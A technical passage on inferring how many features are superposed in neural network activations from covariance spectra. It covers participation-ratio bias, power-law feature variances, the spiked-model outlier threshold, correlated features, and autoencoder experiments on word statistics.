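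These results don't cover superposition, because Fleig and Nemenman assume that n is no larger than d or T, so the rank of UV equals n. They leave the case where n grows in proportion to d to later work. Without noise, the rank alone would give n in this range, and they show how much of that information remains when the data are noisy and limited. They also found that inference becomes harder as n approaches d, because the distribution of correlations approaches a Gaussian and its shape no longer changes much with n.

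Part of the argument still applies under superposition. The correlation between two lists of n random weights has variance 1/n whether or not n exceeds d, so the width of the distribution still depends on n after its shape has stopped changing. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.003. But this width gives the same information as the participation ratio. If all units have equal variance and the mean squared correlation between them is r², then PR = d/(1 + (d − 1)r²), and setting r² = 1/n gives the earlier formula. The width is also just as sensitive to other sources of correlation. If another source adds equally weak correlations between units, r² doubles and the estimate of n halves.

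A later paper by Fleig and Nemenman, *Generative random latent features models and statistics of natural images* (2024), allows more features than variables. In one example, seven features have random directions in two dimensions, and the paper plots 1,000 samples at three levels of sparsity. When each sample contains one feature, the points form a star of seven lines through the origin. With 1.4 features per sample on average, the lines are still visible but blurred. When every sample mixes all seven, the lines disappear. The directions are the same in all three plots, and within each plot the seven feature values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The three covariance matrices are therefore multiples of one another and have the same participation ratio, although the number of features is easy to see in the first plot and impossible in the third.

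### How few samples can look like few features

All of this assumes that the observer knows C. In practice, researchers estimate it from T samples, and random variation between samples makes the estimated eigenvalues more uneven than the true ones. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a formula for the effect on the participation ratio. For randomly directed features of equal variance, it becomes

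1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n + 1/T

The approximation assumes that d, n and T are all large and that the rows of the centred activation matrix have roughly equal lengths, as do its columns. The reciprocals of d, n and T are added in the formula, so the smallest of the three has the most influence. Ignoring the 1/T term gives an estimate of nT/(n + T) for n, which is smaller than both n and T.

The next table applies the formula to a layer with d = 4,096, for samples of 10 million and 483 activations. The smaller size is the number of sentences per language in the same paper's experiment on the language model Llama 3.

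| True number of features | PR, T = 10 million | Estimated n | PR, T = 483 | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (2d) | 2,730 | 8,190 | 410 | 456 |
| 40,960 (10d) | 3,722 | 40,800 | 428 | 477 |
| 409,600 (100d) | 4,054 | 393,000 | 432 | 482 |
| 4,096,000 (1000d) | 4,090 | 2,910,000 | 432 | 483 |

With 10 million samples, the bias is negligible up to about 10d features, but the estimate of n is 29% too low at 1000d. With 483 samples, the participation ratio changes by only about 5% when the number of features grows 500-fold, and the estimate of n is close to the number of sentences in every row.

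Since T is known, an observer can correct for it. The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products of each sample with itself, which do not average out. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* removes these products, along with the products of each unit with itself. In one simulation, the true dimensionality was 50. For 100 units and 200 samples, the formula above gives an uncorrected value of about 29, ignoring noise. The corrected estimator gave values close to 50 across wide ranges of unit and sample counts.

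Correcting for units also removes the 1/d term, so for randomly directed features the result estimates n, even if n is larger than d. If the activity is roughly Gaussian, the remaining random error is typically about 2n/(dT) times the true number. With 483 samples, this is 4% for 10d features, 41% for 100d, and more than 400% for 1000d. With 10 million samples, it is only 0.02% even for 1000d.

In the ideal model, researchers with enough data could count features in superposition from second-order statistics. The correction for units treats the recorded units as a random sample from an unlimited population with independent weights. This is reasonable for a few hundred neurons from a large brain area. In a language model, however, a researcher can record every unit in a layer, so there is no larger population. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the weights still look random after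 training.

### Noise and heavy tails

Measurement noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If noise adds equal variance v along every dimension of a layer with mean eigenvalue 1, the spectrum becomes flatter relative to its mean, and the estimated number of features becomes n(1 + v)². Noise with a tenth of the signal's variance raises the estimate by 21%, and noise with the same variance as the signal quadruples it.

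*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem in language models whose token representations were averages over a limited number of contexts. The variance responsible for the noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so comparing runs would not cancel the bias. The paper splits the contexts into two halves and calculates the participation ratio from the covariance between them, because independent noise in the two halves averages to zero.

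The sampling formula can also fail when activation vectors differ greatly in length. The term 1/T then becomes (1 + c²)/T, where c² is the variance of the squared length divided by the square of its mean. For sparse features that equal +a or −a when active, c² is about 1/(np), where np is the average number of active features. With an average of ten active features, the sampling term grows by about 10%, so sparsity alone has little effect. If only about one input in ten activates any feature, the sampling term is about 11 times as large as 1/T.

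Rare but very large activations have a stronger effect. Suppose one input in 1,000 produces a vector whose squared length is 1,000 times the usual value. The factor 1 + c² is then about 250, so 10 million samples give the same bias as 40,000 samples of equal length. In a layer of 4,096 units, an estimate that ignored sampling would not exceed about 10d features, whatever the true number.

El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, showed that the usual random-matrix models imply data vectors of nearly equal length that are almost perpendicular to one another. The Marchenko-Pastur equation does not hold for elliptical distributions, in which each vector has its own random scale. He recommends plotting histograms of the lengths and angles before relying on the theory. Financial returns often have heavy tails, and *Random matrix theory and robust covariance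 matrix estimation for financial data* found that the sample covariance matrix then overestimates the largest eigenvalues, so PCA tends to underestimate the number of factors driving the returns. For uncorrelated data, replacing the sample covariance with a robust estimator that extreme observations cannot dominate restores the Marchenko-Pastur law.

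## Features of very unequal strength

The estimates of n so far assumed that all features have the same variance, which is unlikely for sparse features. For example, a feature active on 1% of inputs has about 1,000 times the variance of one active on 0.001%, if both have the same size when active. Suppose instead that the features have different variances s₁, …, sₙ but are still uncorrelated and have random directions.

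### The variance-weighted feature count

The eigenvalues of C still add up to the total variance, Σ sᵢ. Their squares add up to the sum of sᵢsⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs. The n pairs of a feature with itself contribute Σ sᵢ², and in the other pairs the squared overlap averages 1/d. Dividing by the squared total gives

1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff, where n_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

This is the earlier formula with n replaced by n_eff, the variance-weighted feature count, which is the participation ratio formula applied to the feature variances instead of the eigenvalues. Estimating C from T samples adds the same term as before:

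1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff + 1/T

A calculation in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) leads to the same result and also allows for noise. If the noise variance is v times the signal variance, the middle term shrinks to 1/((1 + v)² n_eff).

If c is the standard deviation of the feature variances divided by their mean, then n_eff = n/(1 + c²). This equals n when all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise, so under these assumptions an estimate of n_eff is a lower bound on n. For example, 100d features with c = 3 have n_eff = 10d, and so have the same participation ratio as 10d equal features, 0.91d. A spread of c = 3 is not extreme. If the variances follow a log-normal distribution, it means that a typical feature's variance is about 4.6 times larger or smaller than the median.

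### Variances that fall as a power of rank

Many measured spectra follow a power law, in which the eigenvalue of rank m is roughly proportional to m^(−α). *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) found such spectra in several kinds of vision network, with exponents α close to 1 in the networks that generalised best. Recordings from visual cortex give similar exponents. A natural guess is that the feature variances also follow a power law, with sₘ = m^(−α) for the feature of rank m. The table gives n_eff for five values of α.

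| Exponent α | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal variances) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,030 | 32,900 | 278,000 |
| 0.75 | 516 | 1,760 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 58 | 89 | 126 |
| 1.5 | 5.59 | 5.65 | 5.67 |

For exponents α below 1/2, n_eff approaches a fixed fraction of n as n grows. Between 1/2 and 1, it grows as n^(2−2α), which is the square root of n for α = 0.75. When the variances fall as 1/rank (α = 1), their sum is about ln n + 0.58 and the sum of their squares approaches π²/6, so n_eff grows only as the square of a logarithm. Reaching an n_eff of 1,000 would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ features. Above 1, both sums converge, so n_eff approaches a constant, which is about 5.7 for α = 1.5.

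In a layer of 1,000 dimensions where the k-th strongest feature has variance 1/k, the participation ratio is 82 for 100,000 features and 112 for a million. An observer who assumed equal variances would estimate 89 features in the first case and 126 in the second. C has full rank, which requires at least 1,000 features, so the observer could tell that the assumption was wrong, but not by how much.

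### Fleig's model and its equation

Fleig developed a theory of the whole spectrum, not just its participation ratio, for features with power-law variances. It uses Fleig and Nemenman's model for equal features, except that the weights of feature m have variance m^(−α) and n may be larger than d. The feature values, weights and noise are still independent Gaussians.

With unlimited samples and no noise, one equation determines the density of the eigenvalues. Let g be the average of 1/(z − λ) over the d eigenvalues λ, for a number z that is not itself an eigenvalue. This average is the trace of G = (zI − C)⁻¹ divided by d. Since zG = I + CG, taking the trace and dividing by d gives

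zg = 1 + (1/d) Σ sₘ wₘᵀGwₘ

Now remove feature m from C and call the resulting inverse Gₘ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes when one outer product is added to a matrix, gives

wₘᵀGwₘ = wₘᵀGₘwₘ / (1 − sₘwₘᵀGₘwₘ)

The direction wₘ is random and independent of Gₘ, so in high dimensions wₘᵀGₘwₘ is close to g. Substituting this and dividing by g gives

z = 1/g + (1/d) Σ sₘ/(1 − sₘg)

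This is Fleig's equation for unlimited samples, rewritten in terms of feature variances. To get the density at λ, we solve the equation for g with z just above λ in the complex plane, then divide the imaginary part of g by −π. With equal variances, the density follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. For limited samples, Fleig derives a pair of equations with a second unknown, and noise enters through additional factors.

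### Strong features at the top of the spectrum

A feature m whose variance sₘ is much larger than the mean eigenvalue produces an eigenvalue of its own. Its term in the equation becomes infinite at g = 1/sₘ. If the features that make up most of the remaining variance are much weaker, their terms add up to roughly the mean eigenvalue, so feature m's isolated eigenvalue is at about sₘ plus that mean. The ranked eigenvalues therefore follow the ranked variances as long as the variances are well above the mean eigenvalue. Fleig concludes that the power law is preserved only at the top of the spectrum. In the 1,000-dimensional example with variances of 1/rank, only the first 82 features exceed the mean eigenvalue when there are 100,000 features, and only the first 69 when there are a million.

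Fleig tested the theory in simulations with 400 variables, 800 samples and 300 features. The predicted density closely matched the bulk of the simulated eigenvalues at exponents of 0, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.5. Above the bulk were outliers, each belonging to one strong feature. Without noise, the number of outliers rose with the exponent:

| Exponent α | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
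| Outliers | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 17 |

All seven cases had 300 features, so the number of outliers reflects how steeply the variances fall and is a poor estimate of n. Noise reduces the number further by hiding the weaker outliers.

These simulations had fewer features than variables. Fleig also ran the model with 16,000 features in the same 400 variables, or 40 per variable, and the theory again matched the bulk. The effect of the extra features depended on the exponent. At an exponent of 1.5, the outliers barely moved. The predicted first eigenvalue is about 160 times the mean with 300 features and about 154 times with 16,000. This 4% difference is smaller than the eigenvalue's random variation between simulated data sets, which is about 9% at these sizes according to Fleig's formula for strong outliers.

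At an exponent of 0.75, the first eigenvalue fell from about 30 times the mean to about 10 times. At 0.3, the outlier disappeared into the bulk, and the spectrum came close to that of pure noise with 800 samples. Fleig explains this with the central limit theorem. For exponents up to 1, the strongest feature's share of the total variance goes to zero as the number of features n grows, so each recorded value becomes a sum of many small contributions and approaches a Gaussian. At 1, the share shrinks only as 1/ln n, so outliers remain visible for any practical number of features. Above 1, the strongest feature keeps a fixed share, and the outliers remain for any n.

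The spectrum for exponents above 1 can look different in a plot of eigenvalue density alone. Fleig (2025), in *Renormalization group for spectral collapse in random matrices with power-law variance profiles*, studied symmetric random matrices whose entries have power-law variances. For exponents above 1, nearly all the eigenvalues collapse towards zero relative to the few outliers as the matrix grows. A histogram would show a spike at zero and a few separate points, regardless of the number of weak components.

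### The floor made by weak features

A large group of weak features raises every eigenvalue by approximately the same constant, their summed variance divided by d. This is because the term sₘ/(1 − sₘg) is approximately sₘ when sₘg is much smaller than 1, so the group adds only that constant to the right-hand side of the equation. Independent noise of equal variance in every dimension has the same effect.

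The next table shows the effect in a layer of 1,000 dimensions with variances of 1/rank, using solutions of the equation for 100,000 and a million features.

| Rank | Variance of the feature of that rank | Eigenvalue, n = 100,000 | Eigenvalue, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.012 | 1.014 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0166 | 0.0189 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0086 |
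| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0059 |

The 900,000 additional features have a total variance of 2.3. Spread over 1,000 dimensions, this raises every eigenvalue by 0.0023, which is a small change for the largest eigenvalues but increases the smallest by more than 50%. Adding noise with a variance of 0.0023 in each dimension to the layer with 100,000 features would reproduce the last column to within about 0.00001.

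The floor is nearly uniform because the weak features are numerous and similar in strength. Calculated for the 900,000 additional features alone, n_eff is about 589,000, so the variance they contribute along their own principal components differs from the mean by only about 4%. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to all eigenvalues beyond a given rank to study when a regression can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. One condition is that this count is much larger than the number of samples, because the fit can then spread the noise over many unimportant directions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes such low-variance components as having an effect similar to ridge regression, which adds a constant to the diagonal of a matrix. The constant depends on the components'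 summed variance. In both settings, a large group of weak components acts like a multiple of the identity matrix.

The floor stays low when feature variances follow a power law with an exponent α above 1. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove that if n is also at least d, the eigenvalues follow the same power law up to constant factors, for ranks up to a constant times d/ln d. The constants do not depend on n. This is compatible with Fleig's conclusion about the top of the spectrum, because the constant factors allow the eigenvalues to differ from the individual variances. The features beyond rank d have a total variance of about d^(1−α)/(α − 1). Divided by d, this is comparable to the variance of feature d, so the floor cannot rise far above the power law.

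For example, with an exponent of 1.5 and 1,000 dimensions, the lowest eigenvalue is about 1.25 times the variance of the thousandth feature when there are 100,000 features, and would be about 1.45 times that variance if there were infinitely many. With an exponent of 1, the ratio is 3.6 for 100,000 features and 5.9 for a million, and it keeps growing as more features are added.

A long power law in a measured spectrum is therefore also a poor guide to n. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) simulated random projections of 5,000 latent features with power-law variances. The length of the power-law part depended on the smaller of the number of dimensions and the number of samples.

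### Where the number of features still enters

Expanding each term of the equation in powers of g shows exactly what the spectrum contains:

z = 1/g + (1/d)(P₁ + P₂g + P₃g² + …), where Pₖ = Σ sₘᵏ

In this limit, the spectrum depends on the features only through P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₖ is the sum of the feature variances, each raised to the power k. P₁ is the total variance, and n_eff is P₁²/P₂. The number of features is P₀, which is not among the sums that determine the spectrum.

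In principle, an observer who knew every Pₖ exactly could find n by working out each feature's variance and counting them. But weak features contribute almost nothing to any of the sums except P₁. If the variances are 1/rank, going from 100,000 to a million features raises P₁ from 12.1 to 14.4, but raises P₂ by only about five parts in a million. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the random placement of the feature directions changes an estimate of P₂ by about 0.15%, nearly 300 times as much. In practice, weak features therefore affect only the total variance, as does isotropic noise.

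To get n from the total variance, an observer needs to know the law that the variances follow, including that it continues to the weakest feature, and the amount of noise. Suppose that the variances are known to fall exactly as 1/rank, that the strongest is known to be 1, and that there is no noise. Then n is approximately exp(P₁ − 0.58), and for a million features a 1% error in the total changes the estimate by about 15%. This would be a usable measurement, but small departures from the assumptions ruin it:

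- If the layer really has 100,000 features and noise makes up 16% of the total variance, ignoring the noise gives an estimate of a million.
- If the exponent is really 0.95, about 37,000 features give the same total as a million features with an exponent of 1.

The steeper the power law, the harder it is to estimate n from the spectrum. With an exponent of 1.5, going from 100,000 to a million features raises the total variance by less than 0.2%. With an exponent below 1/2, n_eff is nearly proportional to n, so the participation ratio could give n if the exponent were known. The estimate would still lose precision when n is much larger than d, as it does for features of equal strength.

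### Assumptions that real data break

Fleig did not compare the model with real data, and names two simplifying assumptions that such data are likely to violate. First, real spectra often depart from a perfect power law, and their slope can change with rank, so no single exponent fits all scales. Extrapolating a slope fitted to the top of the spectrum to hundreds of thousands of weaker features is then guesswork. Second, the model's noise has equal variance in every direction, whereas real noise can be stronger in some variables than in others or shared between them. Subtracting a constant from every eigenvalue does not remove such noise, because it does not raise them all by the same amount.

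The model also uses Gaussian feature values, so every feature is active on every sample, unlike sparse features. This makes no difference with unlimited samples, because C depends only on variances and covariances, but it can matter with limited samples. In Fleig and Nemenman's simulations for their later paper, the eigenvalue density had two peaks when each sample mixed only a few features. Changing the distribution of the feature weights, for example from Gaussian to ±1, had little effect.

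The assumption that directions are independent of strengths is less plausible for a trained network. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature's importance and sparsity affected whether it shared a dimension with others. If a network keeps its weak features away from the directions of its strong ones, the weak features raise only the lower eigenvalues, so the simple shift no longer holds.

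Paquette and colleagues trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of ranks 11 to 200 in each layer. The fits were close in every layer, but in one network, ResNet-20, the exponent ranged from 0.33 in an intermediate layer to 1.40 in the last. At the lower value, n_eff would be about three-quarters of n, and at the higher value it would stay below 8 for any n. The fits start at rank 11 because the average activations for the ten categories dominate the leading eigenvalues of the trained networks, and a model with independent features has no such categories.

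## Correlated features, and when they show in the spectrum

Real features often occur together. For example, a text that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than most to mention a penalty. Such correlations concentrate variance along a shared direction, and if they concentrate enough of it, one eigenvalue is clearly larger than the bulk.

Suppose a layer has n features of variance 1 in random directions. A group of g features has pairwise correlation r, and all the others are uncorrelated. The combined value (f₁ + … + f_g)/√g then has variance

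s = 1 + (g − 1)r

Every combination of the group's features that is uncorrelated with this one has variance 1 − r. The feature covariance matrix S therefore has one eigenvalue of s, g − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − r, and n − g eigenvalues of 1.

If the directions are random, only these eigenvalues matter for the spectrum of C, because rotating a matrix of independent Gaussian entries does not change its distribution, and random unit directions behave almost like the columns of such a matrix. The correlated group therefore has the same effect as one strong feature of variance s and g − 1 slightly weak ones.

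### The threshold for an outlier

The group produces an outlier eigenvalue only if

(g − 1)r > √(n/d)

and the outlier is then at

λ = s(1 + (n/d)/(s − 1))

Both results follow from the equation for features of unequal variance. With n features of variance 1, it is z = 1/h + (n/d)/(1 − h), where h is the average of 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ (g is now the group size). As before, a strong feature of variance s has its eigenvalue where h = 1/s, and substituting this into the equation gives the position above. However, h must fall as z rises above the bulk, because every 1/(z − λ) falls. Differentiating shows that this holds at h = 1/s only if (s − 1)² > n/d, which is the threshold. At the threshold, the formula gives the upper edge of the bulk, (1 + √(n/d))².

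This is known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved it for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables. Here dimensions correspond to samples and features to variables, so their theorem covers n up to d. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended the formula to n > d and to non-Gaussian entries. One of their simulations corresponds to 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, where the bulk ends at 5.83. In it, S had two large eigenvalues, 4 and 3, which should produce outliers at 6.67 and 6. The outliers were at 6.73 and 6.01 with random entries of ±1, and at 6.40 and 5.85 with Gaussian entries, where the smaller one was only 0.02 above the end of the bulk.

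With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and r = 0.3, the bulk runs from about 4.7 to 17.3, and a group produces an outlier only if (g − 1)r > 3.16.

| Group size | s | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | none |
| 20 | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 41.0 |

A group of 12 is just above the threshold, but its eigenvalue would be less than 0.01 beyond the edge of the bulk, too close to distinguish. For the group of 20, the random choice of directions shifts the outlier by about 0.25 either way, but it stays outside the bulk.

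Adding more features to the layer raises the threshold, because their random overlaps widen the bulk. The next table gives the smallest group that can produce an outlier.

| Number of features | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 10d | 33 | 12 | 5 |
| 100d | 102 | 35 | 13 |
| 1000d | 318 | 107 | 37 |

### Outliers count groups, not features

The position of an outlier depends on the group only through (g − 1)r. In the layer with 10,000 features, groups of 34 features with r = 0.3, 100 with r = 0.1 and 991 with r = 0.01 would each produce an outlier at about 21.9, as would a single feature of variance 10.9. An observer can therefore infer from one outlier that variance is concentrated along one direction, but not how many features are involved.

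The formula assumes that there are few such groups, so that each one above the threshold adds its own outlier. If all 10,000 features belong to groups of 100 with r = 0.3, there are 100 groups, and their eigenvalues affect one another. Solving the equation for this case gives 900 eigenvalues between 3.4 and 11.7 and 100 between 21.5 and 60.2. An observer could still count the 100 groups from the eigenvalues above the gap, but not the 10,000 features.

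Small groups can distort the bulk without producing outliers. If the same features form 1,000 groups of 10, the spectrum is one continuous band whose upper edge moves from 17.3 to about 21.7. Correlations also lower the participation ratio. The formula 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff still applies if we calculate n_eff from the eigenvalues of S, and here n_eff is about 5,500. Anyone who assumed uncorrelated features of equal variance would therefore underestimate n by almost half. If there are more groups than dimensions, the shared directions of the groups are also in superposition, and counting groups becomes as hard as counting features.

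The background features don't need equal variance. In *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, Bai and Yao (2008) extend the theory to an arbitrary background covariance, though this changes the threshold.

A group can also produce more than one outlier. Suppose g features are evenly spaced around a cycle, and the correlation between any two is r times the cosine of the angle between their positions. S then has two equal eigenvalues of 1 + (g/2 − 1)r, one for the cosine pattern around the cycle and one for the sine pattern. With 10 features per dimension and r = 0.3, a cycle needs at least 24 features to produce a pair of outliers.

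All of these positions refer to the true C, so with too few samples a group can stay hidden.

Neuroscientists use the same theory to count cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that fire together. *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez et al., 2011) divides a recording into short time bins, counts each neuron's spikes in each bin and calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If the neurons fire independently, the eigenvalues stay within the Marchenko-Pastur edges for that number of neurons and bins. The paper takes each eigenvalue above the upper edge as evidence of one assembly.

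In a simulation with 32 neurons and 8,000 bins, one assembly of four neurons produced one eigenvalue above the edge, and three assemblies produced three. With 40 neurons and up to ten assemblies, the number of eigenvalues above the edge matched the number of assemblies when assembly neurons fired at least five times their background rate during joint activity, which occurred in 0.5% of bins. When they fired at lower rates, the count was too small. The edges were reliable only with more bins than neurons. When two assemblies shared neurons, the leading principal components mixed their activity, so each component did not necessarily correspond to one assembly even when the count was correct.

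### Features that exclude one another

Negative correlations have a much smaller effect. The shared strength s = 1 + (g − 1)r can rise to g when r is positive, but it cannot fall below zero, because no combination of features has negative variance.

An important example is a group of g mutually exclusive features, meaning that no two are ever active together. If each feature takes the values 0 and 1 and is active with probability p, the correlation between any two is −p/(1 − p). Relative to the variance of one feature, their shared combination has variance (1 − gp)/(1 − p), which is between 0 and 1. The other combinations have relative variance 1/(1 − p).

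Neither value can produce an outlier when n exceeds d. Baik and Silverstein show that small eigenvalues of S then have no effect on the limiting spectrum. Their simulation with 2,000 features also included an eigenvalue of 0.1, for which the theory predicts no outlier. The slightly raised variances would cross the threshold only if p exceeded one half, which is impossible for equally frequent features that exclude one another.

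For example, suppose a layer represents which one of 10,000 equally common words is present. Exactly one feature is active at a time, so the sum of the features is constant and S has one eigenvalue of zero. Its other 9,999 eigenvalues equal p, compared with p(1 − p) for independent features of the same frequency, a difference of 0.01%. C would be almost the same in both cases, even though independent features often occur together and exclusive ones never do. If active features equal +a or −a with equal probability, even this small difference disappears, because the covariance between exclusive features is zero.

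### Correlated pairs in toy models

So far the feature directions have been random, but a trained network can arrange them according to how the features correlate. Elhage and colleagues tested this in toy models with correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. All the features in a correlated set were active on the same inputs, with independent values between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

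With two pairs of features in two dimensions, training placed the features in each pair at right angles if the pairs were correlated, and in opposite directions if they were anticorrelated. Both arrangements fit four features into a square, but their spectra differ. When the features are sparse, the correlation within a correlated pair is close to 0.75. If the square is exact and each feature has variance v, the eigenvalues for the correlated pairs are 3.5v and 0.5v, and the participation ratio is 1.28. The anticorrelated pairs give two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2.

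Strong correlations can also fail to show in the spectrum. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the model could not keep every pair at right angles, and training placed the members of each pair side by side in a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features do not form such a hexagon. Turning a regular hexagon by 120 degrees moves each pair onto the next, so C must be a multiple of the identity, and the spectrum is flat despite correlations of about 0.75.

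A larger network had 20 features in 10 dimensions, divided into two correlated sets of ten. The feature directions were nearly perpendicular within each set but overlapped between sets. If the directions within each set were exactly perpendicular, eight eigenvalues of C would be 0.5v and the other two would add up to 16v. Without correlations, all ten would be 2v. The spectrum would therefore show the two sets but not the 20 individual features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks also keep correlated features perpendicular, PCA might be a reasonable method for inputs that activate only one such set.

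They also found a trade-off between superposition and PCA. If a network can represent only one of two correlated features a and b, the best choice is their principal component, (a + b)/√2. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the number of pairs that collapsed in this way depended on how often they were active:

| Share of inputs on which a pair is active | Outcome |
|---|---|
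| Up to about 5% | No pairs collapsed |
| About 5% to 15% | One pair collapsed |
| About 15% to 20% | Two pairs collapsed |
| About 25% to 50% | All three pairs collapsed |
| Above about 50% | Closest to PCA |

Sparsity therefore favoured keeping the features separate, while correlation favoured combining them. The spectrum does not reliably track this change, because it would be flat both for the hexagon of separate features and for a triangle of three collapsed pairs.

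### Superposition with real word statistics

These toy models used simple, artificial correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on word occurrences in real text, where the features are known and their correlations are realistic.

The data come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. It has one entry per word, equal to 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise. There are about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. An autoencoder of the same form as Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses each sample into d numbers and reconstructs the sample from them.

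Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of word i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

The middle sum is noise that the ReLU and the offset bᵢ have to remove when features are uncorrelated, but it can help when they are correlated. For example, if "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, a positive overlap between their directions lets one help reconstruct the other. When the rank of S is at most d and the data are centred, a linear autoencoder can make the sum exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the part of the feature that the first term leaves out.

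Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it within the chosen tolerance despite the overlaps. It is in nonlinear superposition if recovering it requires a nonlinear decoder, such as one with a ReLU.

### The spectrum of a linear autoencoder

For an autoencoder without the ReLU, we can work out the hidden spectrum exactly. The best offset removes the mean, so we can treat f as centred. The output is then WᵀWf, which always lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. A classical result states that the mean squared error is smallest when WᵀW projects the data onto their first d principal components. Let V be the n-by-d matrix with these components as its columns. WᵀW = VVᵀ implies that W = RVᵀ, where R is a rotation or reflection, so

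C = WSWᵀ = R(VᵀSV)Rᵀ

VᵀSV is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the d largest eigenvalues of S. Since R does not change eigenvalues, **the hidden spectrum is the first d eigenvalues of the data's spectrum**. If the vocabulary grew from 10,000 to 20,000 words without changing the first d eigenvalues, the hidden spectrum would stay the same.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, makes this spectrum steeper. If the penalty is γ times the sum of the squared weights, the network scales down component k according to the m that minimises λₖ(1 − m)² + γm. The solution is m = 1 − γ/(2λₖ), which gives a hidden variance of λₖ − γ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts γ/2 from each eigenvalue and removes components with λₖ below γ/2. The formula again does not involve n.

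Word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, give a closely related result. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised table of word co-occurrences, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. If we weight every word equally and do not subtract the mean, the spectrum of the embeddings consists of that table's largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

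### Twelve features on a cycle

Prieto and colleagues compared autoencoders with and without a ReLU on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year. Each sample has a position on the cycle, and features near that position are more likely to be active.

The linear autoencoder projected the features onto the leading principal components at every hidden size. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in much the same circle. With 6 to 10, it mostly placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove negative interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the circle no longer appeared in the weights.

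The spectrum can show the cycle under either arrangement. If we ignore a small random blur, the default settings in the paper's appendix give S two eigenvalues of about 0.90, two of 0.16 and eight below 0.09. A linear autoencoder with two hidden dimensions keeps the two largest, so its hidden spectrum is flat even though it compresses 12 features.

With six dimensions, the linear autoencoder's eigenvalues are about 0.90, 0.16 and 0.09, each occurring twice. For six perpendicular pairs of opposite unit-length directions, they would be about 1.79, 0.16 and 0.15, again each occurring twice. In both cases the two largest eigenvalues come from the cycle. The participation ratio is about 3.1 for the linear autoencoder and 2.7 for the opposite pairs, so it doesn't give the number of features or clearly distinguish linear from nonlinear superposition.

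### The circle of months

Months in real text show a similar pattern. In WikiText, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the data's entries for the 12 months, the first two components arranged the months in a circle. The month directions learned by a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance (R² = 0.98), although none of the month directions were perpendicular, so the months meet the paper's definition of linear superposition. A two-layer transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far also arranged the months in a circle.

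This PCA used only the 12 month directions, but the layer's activation spectrum combines all 10,000 words. Twelve features on a cycle might not stand out in that spectrum. With 10 randomly directed features per dimension, the ratio in this autoencoder, the months alone would need r above 0.63 to produce a pair of outliers.

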